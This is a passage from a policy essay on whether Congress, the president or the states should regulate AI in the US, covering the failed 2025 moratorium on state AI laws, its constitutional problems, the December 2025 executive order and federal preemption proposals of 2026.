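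Officials who favoured strict enforcement have said much the same. Frazier and Thierer quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". They also cite a 2024 letter in which the Massachusetts attorney general said that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. But Khan and the attorney general were describing what existing law covers, not arguing that states should do without new laws.

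Discrimination law lets rejected applicants sue, but they may not know that software was involved, let alone how it produced the result, so they may have no reason to suspect discrimination. Colorado's new notices and explanations would make discrimination law easier to use.

Existing law can also leave it unclear whom to sue. If a hiring tool discriminates, the employer, the developer or both could be at fault. Levine lists this among the questions that state liability law will have to settle. Colorado's replacement law sets out how to divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits, without creating a new right to sue. This looks like the "clarity or updates to existing laws" that the Cato post recommends. But the moratorium would probably have blocked it, because the bill listed civil liability among the requirements that states could not impose specifically on AI.

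Supporters of the moratorium argued that states should write laws that do not single out AI. Frazier and Thierer suggest that instead of banning AI-driven discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". Their example does not work under the House text, which covered automated decision systems by name. To be safe, the state would have had to write a rule covering all lending decisions, including those people make without software. A ban on discrimination is easy to write that broadly, and most states already have one, but a duty to explain what a program did is much harder to write that way.

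Some opponents went further and argued that the moratorium would have blocked even the old laws. According to a critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the exceptions would save "Nothing". That overstates the reach of the House-passed text, which plainly saved criminal provisions and would probably have left ordinary fraud statutes alone, though nobody could have been sure. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) found no court decisions that did much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean for AI, and expected the answer to take years.

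### The states as laboratories

The main argument for leaving AI to the states is that one state can try a new policy while the rest of the country watches. Justice Louis Brandeis described this idea, and people have called the states "laboratories of democracy" ever since. The Center for American Progress notes that conservatives have celebrated the idea too, and blames the number of state AI laws on Congress's failure to pass any of its own. On this view, a moratorium would stop the experiments that Congress most needs to learn from.

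The states are also closer to the people they govern. Sanders and Schneier argue that if only Washington can regulate AI, companies can still lobby there while residents' state representatives are "powerless". Levine agrees that state and local lawmakers are closer to their constituents' needs, and adds that they better understand how a technology could build on local strengths, but he sees this mainly as a reason for states to find uses for AI.

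Many Republicans agreed with the critics. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), 260 Republican state lawmakers, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a letter to Congress against the moratorium. Late in 2025, after Republican leaders had considered adding preemption to a defence bill, Reason (2025) judged that a separate preemption bill would probably fall short of the 60 votes it needed because of opposition from two Republican senators, Blackburn and Josh Hawley. The magazine called concerns about federal overreach understandable but also saw strong reasons to oppose state regulation.

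The conservative outlet The Daily Signal called the moratorium's attitude to federalism "profoundly wrongheaded". It objected most to the Senate's funding condition, under which smaller conservative states that needed the broadband money would have had to stop regulating AI, while California and New York could have continued. The article's writer feared California setting AI policy for the whole country as much as Huddleston did, but thought the Senate text would make that more likely.

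Libertarians also disagreed among themselves. Pye runs Exiled Policy, a libertarian policy group, and used to work for FreedomWorks, a conservative and libertarian advocacy group. In *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI*, Pye (2025) objected to Congress restricting the states when it was not on course to pass a framework itself. This objection is stronger than a general appeal to states' rights, because Huddleston's case for a pause depends on Congress using the time to pass a framework.

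Levine responds to the laboratories argument by saying that state experiments on digital products can "bubble over" and disrupt life in other states. The laboratories argument works only if the effects of a failed experiment stay within the state. Levine has a good point about rules on training large models, because developers cannot easily vary training by state. His point has little force against New Hampshire's warrant rule, because if the rule hampers the police, the people of New Hampshire will suffer the consequences, and they can vote for someone who will repeal it. Rules on hiring fall in between. A notice to Californians need not affect anyone else, but redesigning a tool to make its decisions easier to explain might affect people in other states.

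Frazier and Thierer add that states could have kept experimenting under the moratorium, as long as their policies were technology-neutral. But some of the questions legislators most want answered are about AI itself. For example, to find out whether telling applicants about hiring software leads to fairer decisions, a state has to pass a rule about that software.

Colorado's legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI act, which small businesses and the governor had criticised, without waiting for Congress to intervene. Because the original act never took effect, other states could not learn whether it would have reduced discrimination, though they learned a good deal about what businesses feared it would cost.

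## Whether Congress, the president or an agency should set the national rule

The federal government could override state AI laws in three ways. Congress could ban state rules without replacing them, or it could replace them with national rules. The president could act without Congress by suing states or withholding grants. Huddleston, who defended a ban in 2025, would leave any lasting rules to Congress and is wary of relying on the president.

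### A ban with nothing in its place

The most serious objection to the 2025 moratorium is that it would have blocked state laws without setting a national rule. Bullock (2025) writes in *AI Federalism* that it would have eliminated nearly all state regulation aimed at AI "and replaced it with nothing".

Huddleston answered that general laws would still have applied and that Congress would have gained time for a debate. These answers are hard to reconcile, because Congress has little to debate if general laws are enough, and if AI needs its own rules, the country could have gone without them for ten years.

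Bullock also doubts that Congress would have used the time to pass a federal framework. Most supporters of the moratorium, he writes, promised that one would follow and did not claim that AI should go unregulated. But with state laws blocked, Congress would have had less reason to act.

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, studied how Congress handled earlier technologies and found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than a single federal rule. In the late 1980s, for example, many states considered bills on nutrition labels, and food manufacturers began asking Congress to preempt them. Congress wrote tough national rules, which states could enforce but not change. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would have removed AI companies' fear of multiplying state requirements, and with it much of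 their reason to accept federal rules.

Since the moratorium's defeat, members of Congress have begun to offer federal safety rules together with preemption, but the defeat may not be the main cause. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

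### The Tenth Amendment

Some critics argued that Congress had no power to pass the House text at all. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* builds its argument on *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about sports betting:

1. Congress may regulate private people and companies, and its rules then override contrary state laws.
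2. Congress may not order a state government to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. Lawyers call such an order commandeering.
3. In *Murphy*, the Court struck down a federal ban on states legalising sports betting. The ban gave private parties no federal rights and placed no federal restrictions on them, so the Court could read it only as an order to the states.
4. The moratorium also told states what not to do. It did not regulate private conduct, and no federal framework for AI existed that it could have been part of.
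5. The moratorium was therefore commandeering, however strong the national interest behind it.

The best reply relies on the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". That ban was also directed at the states, but the Court in *Murphy* distinguished it from commandeering because it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. On this reasoning, the moratorium would have given AI companies a federal right to operate free of most AI-specific state rules.

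The Just Security article answers that the airline ban was part of a comprehensive federal scheme, and that the right must be more than a side effect of a ban on states. Otherwise, Congress could describe any order to a state as a right for somebody. This is a reasonable worry, but a strict version of the test would also threaten the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred certain state taxes without setting up a federal scheme in their place. The article treats the moratorium as a clear violation, but it was probably a closer case.

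If the critics are right, Congress could fix the problem fairly easily. The article accepts that creating an explicit federal right to engage in an activity can count as regulating private conduct, so a sentence giving companies the right to develop and sell AI might have been enough. The Senate's version, which tied the moratorium to broadband money, was also safer on this point, because Congress may attach conditions to grants if they are not coercive. Neither change would have created federal rules to replace the state laws.

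In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) objects more broadly that the House text shut out state law whether or not it conflicted with federal law. That is true, but express preemption often works this way, so it is not in itself a constitutional defect.

Cato has since published a constitutional argument for the other side. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) argues that the Constitution forbids some state laws even if Congress never acts. He means laws that close off a national market, fragment a subject needing one national rule, or hinder federal policy. If a court strikes down such a law and Congress has no power to regulate the subject, the result is "no rule at all", which Frazier says the Constitution tolerates.

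His main precedent is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State refused a man named Buck a certificate to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court ruled for Buck in an opinion by Justice Brandeis, who is better known in this debate for praising state experiments.

Most state AI laws, unlike Washington's, tell companies how to behave and do not decide which companies may compete. Frazier's doctrine would therefore apply to them mainly through its second category, but whether AI needs one national rule is itself in dispute. He presents the doctrine as a starting point for debate and says it gives Congress no new powers. The doctrine would not have answered the *Murphy* objection to the moratorium.

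### Narrow bans and broad frameworks

The Airline Deregulation Act is a better precedent for the moratorium than the two Huddleston cites, the narrow Internet Tax Freedom Act and Section 230. Congress reduced federal control over fares and routes and barred states from imposing their own controls, because it had decided that competition would serve passengers better.

Bullock accepts that this kind of deregulation can be wise, but points out that the airline act displaced little state law. States could still license pilots, zone the land around airports and make airlines pay for damaged luggage. He writes that a ban on every state law "regulating airplanes" would have been out of the question in 1978, even though governments had been regulating air travel for decades.

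Congress has sometimes preempted much more than that. Federal law bars states from setting their own requirements for medical devices, for instance, but it does so within a complex system of federal regulation. The precedents therefore support a narrow ban without replacement rules, or a broad ban with them. Bullock knows of no precedent for a ban as broad as the moratorium without federal rules to replace the state laws.

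Huddleston has a better argument about timing, since she wants Congress to act before a patchwork forms. The historical evidence is mixed on whether Congress can safely wait. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a bill that barred such state laws and set a much weaker federal standard. This suggests that Congress can act quickly to override a single state's law.

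Their account of car emissions suggests the opposite. California set the first limits in the early 1960s. When Congress overrode state rules in 1967, it let California seek a waiver to keep its own, and manufacturers faced two standards. A state that legislates early can thus secure a lasting exception.

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the best time to preempt state laws is after conflicting ones have started to multiply but before they become entrenched. In September 2025, they thought AI had not reached that point. They considered the case for federal rules strongest in model development, the area Huddleston most wants states to stay out of.

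### What a president can do alone

After the moratorium failed, the White House looked for a way to act without Congress. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) reports that a draft executive order on state AI laws leaked on 19 November 2025. The late-2025 Cato Institute post, whose author refers to Huddleston's June arguments as her own, discusses the draft at length.

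Huddleston thought some of it harmless. The Justice Department could already sue states over their AI laws, so telling it to consider doing so only signalled a priority. She had three objections to the rest:

- **It would not last.** A later president could quickly revoke the order, and state laws would remain in force unless courts ruled against them.
- **It resembled legislating without Congress.** The draft tied BEAD broadband money to states' AI laws, much as earlier bills had tried to do. Creating "legislation" by executive order, she wrote, "raises concerns regardless of the administration".
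- **It gave the government a say over truth.** The draft directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to determine which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI. Huddleston replied that a federal decision about what is truthful would threaten free speech just as a state's would.

She also thought Trump was unlikely to issue the order, but he signed a version of it on 11 December. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*, the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of those laws. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state laws.

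The president's legal power to set the national rule is weak. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution does not let a president preempt state AI laws by order, and that Congress has not delegated that power. An article in Tech Policy Press adds that the FCC's authority covers communications providers, not AI companies. The article also cites Senator Cruz's attempt to have Congress attach AI conditions to broadband money as evidence that the Commerce Department could not attach them by itself.

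Cato's response to the signed order, apparently also by Huddleston, was more favourable than these objections suggest. The post calls the order "a positive step" because it recognises the danger of a patchwork and might revive the use of the Commerce Clause against state technology laws. The post repeats that an order is easy to revoke, even by the president who signed it, and that the directions to the FTC are worrying. It omits the objection about broadband money, although the signed order kept that condition. Huddleston seems to have judged the order more by its aim than by its method.

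An episode in June 2026 showed why it matters how the national rule is set. Six months after promising AI companies a minimal national burden, the administration used an export control directive on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them from all its customers. A Cato Institute analysis later compared the episode to "an informal, ad hoc evaluation process".

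### Agencies, ceilings and floors

If Congress legislates, it must also decide how much power to give an agency. In the September 2025 filing, Huddleston argues for narrow mandates modeled on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which gives the FTC specific powers to deal with a particular harm. She warns that a mandate over all "data or AI" could greatly expand the administrative state. She would let the Department of Transportation apply its rules to self-driving cars, for example, but not to a chatbot merely because it can give traffic information.

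She also wants federal law to be "a ceiling not a floor", meaning that states could not add stricter rules. If Congress gave AI developers a week to report serious incidents, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Huddleston's example of what to avoid is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that would have preempted new state privacy laws but left many existing ones in place. A federal floor, or minimum standard, does little to reduce a patchwork because each state can still add its own requirements. The Just Security article argues for a floor because this freedom lets states keep experimenting. One possible compromise, based on the nutrition labelling law, is for Congress to set the rule and let the states enforce it. This would meet Huddleston's demand for uniform rules and ease some of the states' worry that a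 distant federal agency would neglect enforcement.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Cato's scholars do not support every national AI law. In March 2026 they criticized Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation", as quoted in AlterNet's *'Make users numb'*.

The Cato Institute was more favorable to a legislative framework that the White House released the same month. The framework asked Congress to preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI, while sparing state laws on child protection, fraud, consumer protection and zoning. In a post on the framework, the institute welcomed this division of authority but objected to a proposal for age checks, which could threaten privacy and speech. It also wanted Congress to declare that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, a question the White House preferred to leave to the courts.

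The most detailed proposal came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

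Five days later, Huddleston (2026) welcomed the draft "regardless of its specifics" in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* She took it as a sign that Congress would decide AI policy, rather than the states or a series of "impermanent" executive orders. She also warned against overly prescriptive rules, comparing predictions about AI in 2026 with predictions about the internet in 1996.

According to the Cato Institute's longer analysis, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. Licensed private auditors would check their compliance twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, would oversee the auditors and receive $100 million a year.

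The analysis is largely favourable. It notes that licensing auditors could lead to regulatory capture, but favours known rules over the kind of improvised intervention Anthropic had just experienced. This is a considerable change from the 2025 debate, when Huddleston defended a pause with no federal duties attached. The agency's mandate is also fairly close to what she asked for, since its regulatory powers apply to a few large developers and their auditors.

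However, the draft would leave more to the states than Huddleston would. They could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, presumably including through hiring rules like California's. Cato's analysis compares this to car regulation, where federal rules govern manufacturing and state rules govern driving. It expresses doubt that the division would hold, because companies may still adopt one state's rules on use as a national standard.

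Cato's greatest concern is the three-year limit, after which the preemption and most of the federal system would lapse unless Congress renewed them. Cato wants a settled system that companies can plan around. Bullock had argued for short limits in 2025 because AI changes so fast, and he wants Congress to keep revising the division of power as it learns. He thought even three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had not yet come out three years before he wrote.

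Commentators also disagree about how much state law the draft would displace. Its preemption is plainly narrower than the 2025 moratorium's, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says, but Bullock still considers it "sweeping". He calls the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

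A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is meant to address such criticism. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, and generally leave the regulation of deployment to the states. If "new" means that California's and New York's existing laws would stay in force, the bill would have the same flaw Huddleston found in the 2022 privacy bill.

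### Londoño's test and the new Congress

By October the Democrats had a framework too. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, who had helped strike the moratorium, released a set of principles for regulating AI. Two days later, on 9 October, Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at Cato, replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (2026). He accepts that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute".

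Londoño's standard is firmer than Huddleston's. He makes preemption a condition of a good federal law, while in late 2025 she expected it to be part of a solution. By his standard, federal testing of AI models would not be enough if states could add their own requirements.

The midterm elections in November made such a law harder to predict. Londoño (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* on 13 November that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed AI regulation, but any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that favoured light regulation. He saw this as an opening for modest rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

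That could happen, but a veto only blocks federal bills. If Congress and the president cannot agree, state laws stay in force, which Cato's scholars have been trying to prevent. The president's position may also change. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, Londoño himself warned the administration against backtracking and answering each advance in AI with "panic and heavier regulation".

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws. Reason reported that Trump publicly asked Republicans for one in late 2025. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) argues that preemption will need support from both parties. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel 2026) found more willingness in September to regulate AI development, but no quick way to pass a law.

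The December 2025 order has not settled who should set the national rule. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, though she thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions are due to take effect two days before that Congress meets.
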